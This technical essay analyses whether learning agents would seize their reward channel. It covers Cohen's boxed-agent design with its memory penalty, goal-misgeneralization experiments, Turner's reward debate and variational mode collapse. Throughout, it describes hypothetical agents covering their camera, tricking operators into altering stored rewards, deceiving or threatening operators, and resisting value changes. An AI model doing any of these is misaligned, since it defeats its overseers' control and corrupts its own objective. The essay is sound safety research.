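Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior, which measures the agent's initial uncertainty, and w(μ) and w(π^h) are the prior weights of the true environment and the mentor's true policy. In any episode, the agent's expected information gain is at least the exploration probability times IG. Since the exploration probability is at most η times IG, this expected gain is at least the squared probability divided by η. The agent's initial uncertainty is finite, so the total information it can expect to gain over its life is also finite. The bound includes the two prior weights because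 the theorem concerns what happens in the true environment rather than what the agent expects to happen.

The theorem does not imply that the mentor's work ever ends. If the probability of exploring in episode i were 1/i, the squares of these probabilities would add up to about 1.6, but the mentor would still take about 14 of the first million episodes and would be needed occasionally after that. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. They suggest that operators satisfied with the agent's performance could then dismiss the mentor, though the operators would lose any guarantee of further improvement.

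The agent does not learn where its reward comes from by exploring through the mentor. Matched hypotheses about reward predict the same results for everything a well-behaved mentor does, so watching the mentor cannot change their relative odds. If the agent keeps a record of its mentor's good behaviour, it also comes to see tampering by the mentor as less and less likely. The exploration probability can fall to zero while the agent still cannot tell which hypothesis is correct.

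### The rival explanations inside the box

Cohen and colleagues recognize the problem. After an episode ends, its rewards remain in the computer's memory, where somebody could change them. The agent might therefore hypothesize that its reward is what the operator gave (a version of the world-state hypothesis) or what the computer has stored (a version of the signal hypothesis). If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both can be accurate for everything the agent has done. Under the stored-number hypothesis, the agent would have a reason to trick the operator into starting, after leaving the room, a process that alters the memory. They conclude that a diagram showing that the agent has no real reason to influence the outside world is not enough, because the agent plans with its own world-model, not with the diagram.

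Their remedy is a prior that penalizes memory use. They represent each world-model as a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine can use only a tape of limited length. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape, but cannot output any rewards. A world-model has to simulate the outside world on the limited tape if an episode's rewards depend on what happens outside the room. Otherwise, it can leave that work until the episode is over. The prior multiplies a world-model's weight by a constant β, between 0 and 1, for each unit of memory it uses during the episode. Ten extra units reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand at β = 0.5, and by a factor of ten billion at β = 0.1.

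The data can still favour memory-intensive world-models by chance, but the proof shows that the likelihood ratio in their favour exceeds c infinitely often with probability at most 1/c. If the penalty is severe enough to put the prior odds above 100 to 1 in favour of the true model, these models have less than a 1 percent chance of returning to the top of the posterior infinitely often. To turn this into a safety result, Cohen and colleagues also assume that any sufficiently accurate world-model in which outside events affect the current episode's rewards uses more memory than the true model. Under that assumption, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with harmless world-models approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

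They tested the assumption only loosely, by asking whether larger environments require larger networks. From the public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple control tasks, they selected the agent with the smallest neural network among those that scored above the median in each of ten environments. They used the width of the largest hidden layer as a proxy for memory. The width was 20 for an environment described by 2 numbers, 64 and 128 for environments with 8 numbers, and 400 and 1,600 for two environments with 24 numbers.

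The trend goes in the predicted direction but is weak evidence about the assumption. The networks for the two environments described by 24 numbers differ fourfold in width, and one environment described by 3 numbers needed a width of only 8. Several of the agents came from model-free methods, whose networks choose or score actions and don't predict the environment. The leaderboard compares different tasks, whereas the assumption concerns two world-models of the same room, one of which also tracks what happens outside. Cohen and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and suggest comparing pairs of environments in which one contains the other.

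### What the box does and what the point estimate does

The box and the episode limit actually make power over the outside world useless to the agent. Without them, the most probable world-model would eventually be one in which the agent gets more reward by taking control of it, and an agent planning with that model would do so. Using a point estimate would not prevent this, because the one hypothesis it keeps would be true.

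The data cannot distinguish two matched explanations, so the memory penalty determines which one is more probable. The point estimate then discards the other entirely. Suppose the stored-number hypothesis keeps a millionth of the posterior, which ordinary episodes would never reduce. An agent that averaged over its whole posterior could still act on that hypothesis whenever doing so gave up no other reward, for example by adding a harmless-looking request for the operator to carry out after leaving. An agent that plans with only the most probable world-model assigns that request no value. The point estimate therefore makes this design somewhat safer, but only because the prior has already made a harmless hypothesis the most probable.

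An accident could undo this if it altered the stored rewards and the agent's later observations reflected the change. The odds could then shift as they did after the smudge, and a severe memory penalty would only increase the evidence needed. Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. They also give no formal guarantee for the period before the agent settles on harmless world-models, but they argue informally that it will learn early on, partly from the mentor's episodes, that opening the door brings no more reward.

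The design does not stop the agent from seeking high reward inside the room. The agent has an incentive to give the operator convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, and could even threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think that people could find and fix deception in this setting by trial and error. They argue that the operator could defeat a threat by doing nothing in the outside world after leaving the room.

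### The epistemic POMDP

Planning with a single best guess also fails on ordinary tasks that don't involve tampering. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) ask why reinforcement-learning agents often do badly in situations slightly different from those in training. They argue that limited training data make every problem partially observed, because the agent doesn't know which of the environments consistent with its data it is in. They call the resulting problem an "epistemic POMDP", after the partially observed Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state. At the start of each episode, one environment is drawn from the agent's posterior, and the agent has to do well without knowing which.

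A robot that feeds otters illustrates the idea. In each zoo, it can find the otters by reading a hand-drawn map or by peeking through the enclosure windows, which works 95 percent of the time. In the training zoos it learns to read every map perfectly, so if it optimizes only for those zoos, it never learns to peek. In a new zoo it might misread the map, and if it does so more than 5 percent of the time, it would do better to peek.

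In a small experiment, agents labeled pictures of clothing, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong guess and up to 20 guesses per picture. An agent trained with a standard algorithm learned to choose its single best label every time. When that label was wrong, the agent repeated it until it ran out of guesses, even though the first penalty had ruled it out. An agent that used the same kind of network but eliminated each failed label did better on new pictures.

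Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy under uncertainty may take actions that are not optimal in any of the candidate environments. For example, an agent might face two equally likely environments with the same three actions. Staying put always earns 0. One switch earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and the other switch does the reverse. Each switch loses 0.5 a step on average, so an agent without memory should always stay put, even though each environment has a switch that would earn more. Testing in the box-and-camera problem is similarly second best under both hypotheses, so a method that considers only actions that are best under some hypothesis will never choose it.

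A policy can be optimal in 99 percent of the candidate environments and still do worse than choosing at random. If switching earns 1 in those environments and −200 in the remaining 1 percent, always switching loses about 1 point a step on average, and choosing at random loses half as much. A point-estimate planner would always switch, because switching earns 1 in its most probable environment.

Ghosh and colleagues' practical method, LEEP, trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalized them for disagreeing. On Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, each agent trained on 200 levels per game. LEEP did better on new levels than a standard algorithm in three of the four games and about as well in the fourth. With only 50 training levels in a maze game, the standard agent did worse on new levels after training than before, and LEEP avoided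 this. But LEEP's policies have no memory, so they cannot test something and remember the result. Ghosh and colleagues call their approach a crude approximation to the full problem.

Later work has restored the agent's ability to test rival explanations. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the posterior with several learned world-models and trains an agent with memory to do well on average across them. In one example, there are two slot machines, and the training data cover only one, which pays out half the time. When the agent can play for itself, it briefly tries the unfamiliar machine and then keeps to whichever is better. Agents with a large enough penalty for uncertainty never try it. The method, NEUBAY, was competitive with the leading cautious methods across 33 datasets and set new records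 on 7. Designers thus have a commercial reason to give agents the curiosity that a point estimate removes, even if they aren't thinking about reward channels.

Ni and colleagues also point out that the data determine a single fitted world-model's predictions only for the situations and actions they contain. An agent that has only seen normal operation, for example, has no data on what happens when it covers the camera. Separately trained models can disagree about the outcome, which gives the agent a reason to be uncertain. A single network returns one prediction, so whether a planner that relies on it does its work or seizes control of its reward depends on how that network happens to extrapolate.

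## Which explanation a trained system keeps

When two explanations fit a system's data equally well and the system keeps only one, its bias determines which. In a Bayesian agent this bias is the prior, and in a neural network it is the inductive bias, the tendency of the network's design and training method to settle on one such solution rather than another.

### Counting the extra bits

Agents in the style of AIXI give short hypotheses more weight. Each world-model is a computer program, and its prior weight is proportional to 2 to the power of −ℓ, where ℓ is the program's length in bits. If two programs fit the data equally well, the odds between them stay at

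$$\frac{w(\text{signal})}{w(\text{world-state})} = 2^{-(\ell_{\text{signal}}-\ell_{\text{world-state}})}$$

Every bit that the signal hypothesis needs beyond its rival halves its odds.

Cohen's example of a large gap is a program that has only seen chess boards and played chess. It can explain its rewards with the hypothesis that the world is a chess board and winning brings reward. The signal hypothesis also has to describe Earth, a computer that simulates chess games, and the memory cell that records who won. If the extra description took only 100 bits, the odds against the signal hypothesis would be about 10³⁰ to 1.

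An agent that works in the physical world needs Earth, cameras and computers in its world-model anyway, because it has to predict what it will see. Both hypotheses therefore contain the same long description, which cancels out of the ratio of their probabilities. They differ only in the last step, which ties reward to the number on the box in one and to the number in the camera image in the other. If the second, the signal hypothesis, takes 2 more bits to describe, the odds against it are 4 to 1, and its probability p is 20 percent.

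The table applies this to the worked example, in which honest work earns 0.6 a step and a test takes ten steps.

| Length of the signal hypothesis compared with its rival | p | Point-estimate planner | Exact agent planning 1,000 steps ahead | Exact agent planning 1,000,000 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit shorter | 67% | seizes | tests | tests |
| 1 bit longer | 33% | works | tests | tests |
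| 6 bits longer | 1.5% | works | tests | tests |
| 10 bits longer | 0.1% | works | works | tests |
| 20 bits longer | 0.0001% | works | works | works |

A one-bit difference in program length is enough to determine whether the point-estimate planner works honestly or seizes the reward channel. Changing the programming language can easily add or remove a few bits, so a designer could not rely on such a thin margin. The exact agent leaves the channel alone only when the margin is much larger, and the margin it needs grows with its planning horizon.

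The point estimate also doesn't account for how many versions a hypothesis has. Suppose the signal hypothesis has eight versions, such as the camera image, the wire and the memory cell, and each is 3 bits longer than a single world-state hypothesis. Each version then has an eighth of the world-state hypothesis's weight, so the eight together equal it and p is 50 percent. An exact agent would add up the versions and test, while a point-estimate planner would compare them with the world-state hypothesis one at a time and keep working.

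### Cohen's case against a large bias

Cohen claims only that advanced agents will not rule out the signal hypothesis in advance, not that it starts out as the more probable explanation. His defence depends on what people will use advanced agents for. Economically useful work usually involves the physical world, and an agent that does such work has to model the kind of machinery that the signal hypothesis refers to.

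One objection is that some toy worlds are useful too. DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched a small space of mathematical possibilities for faster ways to multiply matrices. Cohen answers that people had to notice that a solution inside that small world would be valuable outside it. He expects a very advanced agent to be better than its designers at spotting such problems, so operators with real-world goals would have little reason to confine it to a toy world. He also expects developers to build many agents on top of pre-trained world-models, so those agents would start with a description of cameras and computers.

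In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove, much as Nayebi does, that any agent able to generalize to multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that harder goals or better performance require a more accurate model. A capable agent in an office or a factory therefore probably has a model of the objects around it. But that model may not cover the agent's own reward channel, since the agent could pursue many multi-step goals without having to predict what happens to its camera.

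Cohen gives a 25 percent chance that the assumption about bias fails for at least 35 percent of very advanced agents, a 10 percent chance that it fails for at least 75 percent, and a 3 percent chance that it fails for at least 90 percent. These figures too are deliberately optimistic. How much bias counts as large depends on the agent. In the table, a 10-bit bias stops an exact agent from testing if it plans 1,000 steps ahead, but not if it plans a million steps ahead. A designer can also create a bias on purpose, as with the memory penalty in Boxed Myopic AI.

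### Whether trained agents pursue reward at all

The argument so far assumes that the agent is trying to maximize reward and is unsure only about where reward comes from. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that training usually produces such an agent. His claim concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network's weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward when it can either get reward or complete the task, but not both.

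Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens whatever processing led to that, such as recognizing trash and moving towards it. Suppose the robot later learns that the button causes these changes and considers pressing it itself. Turner argues that it would have no motive to do so, because training has never strengthened any tendency to seek button presses. Pressing the button would also train the robot to press it again, and a robot that cares about tidying would avoid this because it can foresee that it would then tidy less.

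Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, so training need not produce agents that seek reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training equally favours seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red objects. The likelihood ratio between these possible aims of a trained network is again 1. Turner adds that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making this their aim.

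Turner agrees with Cohen that AIXI, an exact Bayesian agent, would seize its reward. Unlike Cohen, he denies that real systems become more like AIXI as training makes them more capable.

Cohen replies that his critics have good reasons to think an agent will entertain the world-state hypothesis, but mistake them for reasons to think it will entertain no other. He grants that a chess program could win without thinking about reward, but argues that an agent that has to master many unfamiliar tasks could not. He also thinks the comparison with people misleads his critics. People don't devote their lives to stimulating their brains' reward circuits, and he attributes this to evolution having written many goals directly into the brain. Teenagers, for example, feel attraction before any romantic experience could have rewarded it. A commenter on Cohen's essay answers that the critics' theory of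 the brain already includes hard-wired reward circuits and learning by prediction, so the critics had not assumed that reinforcement explains everything.

The same commenter gave the counterexample of a monk who believes that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation but refuses them because he knows they would change what he wants. Cohen replied that an agent's deeper motives don't matter, and that a video-game player who works out what earns points and then pursues it is deliberately seeking reward, whatever the reason. Another commenter pointed out that such a player does not want points from cheating, so the player behaves like a reward maximizer only when cheating is not an option.

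That last objection shows where the two sides differ. Cohen's agent treats reward as evidence about its goal, so the result of a card test can change what it pursues. Turner's agent already has a goal from training, and a card test would only teach it about how its training works, not whether trash belongs in the can. By Good's reasoning, this information is valuable only if it could change what the agent does. It might do so if the agent wants to protect its values. Turner's essay quotes Quintin Pope, another critic of the reward-seeking picture, as saying that an AI would probably want control of the button to keep training from changing its values. Such an agent could seize the channel without ever adopting the signal hypothesis as its goal.

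Other researchers discussed the selection argument in the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*. Alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions for their expected reward will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task, so training will favour it over time. Steve Byrnes considered the case where reward and task completion coincide in the agent's first experiences. He thinks the agent might come to value the task, the reward or both, and that it is hard to predict which. Lukas Finnveden thought a lasting attachment to the task was plausible if reward and task completion differed only when an agent seized its reward. He doubted it for systems that learn from human ratings, where every mistaken rating separates reward from the task, because such systems can almost always do slightly better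 by working out what the rater will like.

Turner noted that training on a wide mix of tasks might strengthen reward-seeking, since reward would be the one thing the tasks had in common. He also noted that he had not analysed systems that start as pre-trained language models. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a language model already has the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that standard training alone will not turn a system into a reward optimizer.

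### Goals that earn the same reward in training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of an agent that keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level fit the training equally well. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

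A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why scores alone can hide which explanation an agent keeps. A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels, because the coin often lay in its path. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent kept moving to the right, past the coin, and its small advantage could easily come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

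Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so it had learned to pursue colour rather than shape. Nothing in the task favoured colour, and they concluded that inductive bias largely determines which goal a network learns. They expect networks to prefer goals that depend on simpler features or provide more frequent feedback. In another game, they rewarded an agent only for opening chests and trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

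Different parts of a network can learn different goals. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest estimates near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned the goal of being next to the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. A researcher who looked only at the critic's estimates would therefore have misjudged what the agent would do.

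### How much evidence it takes to correct a network

Including some training levels where the goals call for different actions can correct the bias. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of each level later found coins anywhere in a level.

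In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the rival explanations lead to different behavior, from one in 100,000 to one in 10. In their simplest game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner, so it could learn to go to the corner or to the cheese. With standard training on randomly drawn levels, it learned to go to the corner unless about 10 percent of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. A game with keys and chests had a similar threshold. In a third game, where the cheese was on a dish in most levels, moving it off the dish in 1 percent of levels was enough for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese.

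An exact Bayesian learner would need far fewer examples than network training does, because a single clear example can shift its odds sharply. In network training, the weight of that example depends on how much average reward the current behaviour loses on it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a related theorem. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that training gets within ε of the best average return, and that the intended goal and a rival goal require different behaviour in at most a fraction ε of training levels. Training can then produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly, because failing in so few levels lowers the average return by at most ε. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not that it is likely.

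Rare accidents may therefore matter less to a trained network than to an agent that updates by Bayes' rule. One smudge on the lens turned the previous section's point-estimate planner towards seizure. A network trained on average reward might hardly change after the same event, unless exploiting such events earned it a lot of reward.

The remedy that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study is to train against regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return that the policy actually gets. The ideal policy has the smallest regret in its worst level:

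$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)\Big]$$

Here V(π;θ) is the expected return of policy π in level θ. In practice, an adversary looks for levels in which the current policy has high regret and trains the policy on them. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary keeps giving it those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best return under any new mixture of the same levels.

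The practical methods did not reach the ideal, but most did better than standard training. In the corner game, every regret-based method succeeded when the cheese was away from the corner in 1 percent of the underlying levels. The most flexible adversary, which also edits levels to make new ones, succeeded in all three games at every share above zero when it had exact regret values. When it had to estimate regret from the best return the agent had achieved in a level, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. High returns in that game are hard to find by chance, so the estimates were misleading.

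### The reward signal as the rival goal

More recent work has found similar ambiguities in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) studies multiple-choice questions in which the reward is correct but correlates with the position of the answer, much as the coin did with the end of the level. Every training example is factually correct, but training still separates the model's reasoning from the answer it selects, so one part of the system can be a poor guide to another, as with the actor and the critic.

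None of these experiments tests the signal hypothesis. The rival goals are the end of a level, a colour, a set of keys or the position of an answer, all features of the task rather than of the machinery that delivers the reward. Seizing the channel also differs from goal misgeneralization in that it earns a great deal of reward, whereas a mouse that runs to an empty corner earns little. The game-playing agents of Langosco and of Abdel Sadek also had no memory within an episode, so they could not have run an experiment on their reward and acted on the result.

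The closest parallel is a theoretical one in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which considers training an AI system to report what it knows by giving it labelled examples. Even if the labels are always correct, the system could learn to predict either the correct labels or the labels a human engineer would give, and both policies are optimal in training. The human labels correspond to the camera's reading, and the truth corresponds to the number on the box. The paper also proves, more generally, that training in an environment that is ambiguous between two goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

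Training against regret would not remove this ambiguity. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a reliable reward favours the true goal wherever the goals diverge, and they acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in exactly those cases. In the box and camera example, the goals diverge in levels where the agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. If training uses the reward that the camera delivers, covering the lens earns 1 a step and honest work earns 0.6. The honest policy then has a regret of 0.4 a step, so the adversary would choose levels with cards and train the agent to cover its camera. Designers could avoid this in a simulator by reading the number on the box directly from the simulator's memory. But that memory would then be the channel that delivers the reward, and a signal hypothesis that tied reward to it would fit every training level.

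## Variational approximations: collapse, blending and lost correlations

Training leaves a network with whichever explanation its inductive bias favours. A variational approximation could keep both explanations, because it replaces the posterior with another distribution rather than a single hypothesis. Whether it does depends on the family of distributions the designer chooses and on how the method measures closeness to the posterior.

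### Two directions of closeness

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between an approximation q and a posterior p is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_\theta q(\theta)\,\ln\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}$$

where θ is a hypothesis or a setting of a network's weights. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions match. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Swapping q and p gives a different number, so the order matters. KL(q‖p) is the reverse divergence, and KL(p‖q) is the forward one.

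Variational methods usually minimize the reverse divergence, because they can do so without knowing the posterior. For data D, they minimize a quantity called the variational free energy:

$$F[q]=\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln q(\theta)-\ln p(\theta,D)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)-\ln p(D)$$

The last term does not depend on q, so lowering F brings q closer to the posterior. This avoids calculating p(D), which would require a sum over every hypothesis. It requires only averages over q, which the designer chooses so that they are easy to compute. The forward divergence requires averages over the exact posterior, which *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (2024) notes are computationally hard to get.

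The reverse divergence is infinite if q gives any probability to something the posterior rules out, but dropping a hypothesis that the posterior allows adds little to it. The forward divergence is infinite if q rules out something the posterior allows. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, illustrate the difference by fitting one bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimizing the reverse divergence places the curve on the dominant peak, while minimizing the forward divergence stretches it over both.

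### A family with room for both hypotheses

Suppose that the approximation has an explicit variable h for "which hypothesis is true", plus a separate distribution over the remaining unknowns under each hypothesis. The reverse divergence is then smallest when

$$q(h)\;\propto\;p(h)\,e^{-D_h}$$

Here p(h) is the exact posterior probability of hypothesis h, and D_h is the error, in nats, that the family makes in approximating the remaining unknowns under h. If the errors are equal across hypotheses, they cancel, and each hypothesis keeps its exact probability. For example, if p, the exact probability of the signal hypothesis, is 30 percent, the agent still assigns it 30 percent and still tests.

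Unequal approximation errors shift the split between the two hypotheses, even though the errors are not evidence about reward. If the variational family fits the details of the signal hypothesis 1 nat worse than those of the world-state hypothesis, p drops from 30 percent to about 14 percent. An excess error of about 3.3 nats pushes p below 1.5 percent, the level below which the exact agent in the worked example stops testing. If the family instead fits the world-state hypothesis 1 nat worse, p rises to 54 percent.

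### Collapse onto one hypothesis

Many systems have no such variable. The common choice that needs the least computation is a factorized, or mean-field, approximation, which treats every unknown as independent of the others. It handles the two explanations of reward poorly because they make separate unknowns depend strongly on each other.

Suppose an agent has two yes-or-no questions: does reward come from the signal, and does covering the camera change the reward? The exact posterior gives 30 percent to "yes" on both, 70 percent to "no" on both, and nothing to mixed answers. A factorized approximation has one probability for each question and multiplies them to get the probability of each pair. If it left either question open, at least one mixed pair would get some probability, and the reverse KL divergence would be infinite. The approximation therefore has to be certain about both.

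A factorized approximation has an error of −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, if it puts all its probability on the world-state pair, and −ln 0.3, or 1.20 nats, if it puts it all on the signal pair. The best factorized approximation therefore puts all its probability on the world-state hypothesis. In the worked example with 1,000 steps, a planner using this approximation works without testing, as a point-estimate planner would. With the same data, the exact agent values a test at 713 and honest work at 600, so it tests.

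The usual algorithm, however, improves one factor at a time, so it can get stuck on the less probable pair. Changing the answer to only one of the questions would produce a pair that the posterior rules out, so neither change looks like an improvement. A planner stuck there is certain of the signal hypothesis and seizes the channel, although that plan is worth only 300 under the exact posterior. A planner that found the most probable hypothesis would not make this mistake when the signal hypothesis has a probability of 30 percent.

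The collapse can happen even when the mixed pairs are possible. If the exact posterior gives each of them a probability of 0.1 percent, the algorithm can settle with p at either about 0.15 percent or about 99.7 percent. The exact agent tests at 30 percent, but it would work at the lower value and seize at the higher one.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025), in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, prove a general version of this result. They fitted a factorized approximation to an equal mixture of two round, bell-shaped clouds placed diagonally. When the clouds were far apart, the fit covered only one of them, and the starting point could determine which. Their theorem holds for every optimum, so a better optimization algorithm would not prevent the collapse. By their formula, if the two clouds in a 70/30 mixture have centres at least 3 standard deviations from the midpoint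 along two axes, the best factorized approximation puts at most 1 percent of its probability on one of them.

They also show that the choice jumps as the weights of the two components change. When each component is itself factorized, the switch comes at 50 percent, the point-estimate planner's threshold. Otherwise it comes at

$$w^*=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,a_1-a_0}}$$

where w is the weight of component 0, and a_0 and a_1 are the errors of the best factorized fit to each component. Let component 0 be the signal hypothesis. If the family fits the world-state hypothesis 1 nat worse, the threshold falls to 27 percent, and an agent with p at 30 percent ends up certain of the signal hypothesis. A planner that averages over its posterior would have gone on working.

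### Avoiding the collapse

Sheng and colleagues address this by rotating the axes. Two clouds placed diagonally differ along both the horizontal and the vertical axis. After a 45-degree rotation they differ along only one, so a factorized distribution can fit them exactly. The method learns the rotation together with the approximation.

The box and the camera allow a similar change of variables. We can keep the question of whether reward comes from the signal, and replace the question about covering the camera with whether the two original answers agree. The posterior is then 30 percent on the first question and certain on the second, whatever the answer to the first. This makes the two independent, so the factorized approximation is exact and the agent tests. Two designers with the same data, prior and algorithm could therefore end up with one agent that experiments on its reward and another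 that never does, only because they described the unknowns differently.

Training can also lose a hypothesis that the variational family can represent. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) studies a target with two peaks and a family that can represent both. Ordinary training could still collapse onto one of them. Starting at a high temperature, which flattens the target, and cooling on a suitable schedule avoided the collapse, even when it was otherwise unavoidable.

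The effect of a collapse depends on how the agent handles new data. Some systems refit the approximation to the whole record each time, so an accident can switch them to the signal hypothesis, just as it can switch a point-estimate planner. Other systems use the last approximation as the prior for the next update. If that approximation gives the signal hypothesis a probability of exactly 0, Bayes' rule keeps it at 0 whatever the agent later observes.

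### Correct probabilities, lost correlations

Minimizing the forward divergence avoids the collapse, but the best factorized approximation then treats the two questions as independent. It gives each "yes" its correct probability of 30 percent.

| Reward source, effect of covering the camera | Exact posterior | Factorized, reverse KL | Factorized, forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal, covering changes reward | 30% | 0% | 9% |
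| World state, covering changes nothing | 70% | 100% | 49% |
| Signal, covering changes nothing | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| World state, covering changes reward | 0% | 0% | 21% |

The forward version puts 42 percent of its probability on combinations that make no sense. It still gives the right probability for the signal hypothesis alone. But a planner that bases the value of seizing on the source of reward gains nothing from a test. Covering the camera would answer the second question, though in the approximation that answer doesn't change the probabilities for the first. After either result p is still 30 percent, so the planner would go back to work, and the ten steps would be wasted. This planner behaves like the one that averages over hypotheses and ignores learning.

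The agent again has a motive to test if its planner uses the second question to calculate the payoff from seizing, because a test answers that question. Whether the agent experiments then depends on which of two equivalent variables its planning code uses.

Factorized approximations can lose the same correlation even when the posterior has only one peak. Suppose an agent predicts its reward as one weight times the number on the box plus another weight times the number the camera sees. Both weights start with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward has noise of variance 1. The agent then sees 999 rewards, with both numbers equal to 1 each time. The data fix the sum of the weights near 1 but give no information about their difference.

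Phan and colleagues give the formula for the best factorized approximation to a bell-shaped posterior, fitted by the reverse divergence. The approximation keeps the posterior's mean and sets each variance to the reciprocal of the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix. In this example, that matrix has 1,000 in each diagonal entry and 999 elsewhere, so the formula gives the following results.

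| Standard deviation of the agent's belief about | Exact posterior | Factorized |
|---|---|---|
| the sum of the weights (reward in normal operation) | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| the difference between the weights | 1.41 | 0.04 |
| the weight on the camera | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The exact posterior over the difference is as wide as the prior. The factorized posterior puts nearly all its probability on reward depending half on the box and half on the camera, although no reading gives evidence about that split. If a planner is certain that covering the camera would bring about 0.5 a step and honest work 0.6, it gains nothing from checking.

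In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) explain the first row. They show that in linear regression a factorized approximation can be too uncertain about its predictions in the directions where the training data concentrate, although researchers usually describe such approximations as overconfident. By the same logic, the approximation is overconfident where data are scarce. For a reward-driven agent, that includes every case where the camera and the box disagree. An engineer who checked the agent's uncertainty on ordinary data would find it slightly too cautious.

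### A blend that is neither hypothesis

A bell curve can also blend two hypotheses that are separate in the posterior. Let g be the share of the reward that follows the camera when the camera and the box differ. Under the world-state hypothesis, g is 0, and under the signal hypothesis, it is 1. Suppose the posterior has a narrow peak at each value, with standard deviation 0.05 and weights of 70 percent at 0 and 30 percent at 1.

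A bell curve fitted in the reverse direction again collapses onto the peak at 0. One fitted in the forward direction matches the posterior's mean and variance, so its centre is at 0.3 and its standard deviation is 0.46. The exact posterior gives almost no probability to values near 0.3. A planner that took the centre as its best guess would treat reward as 30 percent camera and 70 percent box, a mixture that matches none of the hypotheses.

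An agent that plans for learning with the forward bell curve still tests, but it values testing less than the exact agent does. If g also determines the reward per step from seizing, the agent values a perfect ten-step test at about 665, while the exact agent values it at 713. Honest work is worth 600. The bell curve makes middling results likely, and a result of 0.4 or 0.5 would not change what the agent does. Under the exact posterior, a test always ends near 0 or 1. The agent with the bell curve therefore starts testing only when p reaches about 10 percent, while the exact agent starts at 1.5 percent.

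### Thompson sampling with an approximate posterior

Phan and colleagues studied how inference errors affect Thompson sampling, a method that draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acts as if it were true. They used the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, or arms, with unknown average rewards. They measured performance by total regret, which grows more and more slowly for a good learner. Linear regret means that the agent keeps losing a fixed amount per step.

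Regret may not stay low even if the approximation's error stays below a small constant at every step. Under the forward divergence, an approximation can shift a little probability from the better arm to the worse one each time. With an error of at most 0.1 nats, the agent can pick the worse arm about 9.5 percent of the time indefinitely.

Under the reverse divergence, the approximation can put all its probability on the worse arm. Suppose the posterior gives that arm a 70 percent chance of being best, and playing it reveals nothing about how the two arms compare. The error is −ln 0.7, or 0.36 nats, and it is the same after a million steps because the agent's actions never change the posterior. The approximation collapses in the same way in the box-and-camera example, where honest work corresponds to the uninformative arm. If the signal hypothesis is true, the working agent gets 0.4 less reward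 per step than it could, while the approximation error never grows.

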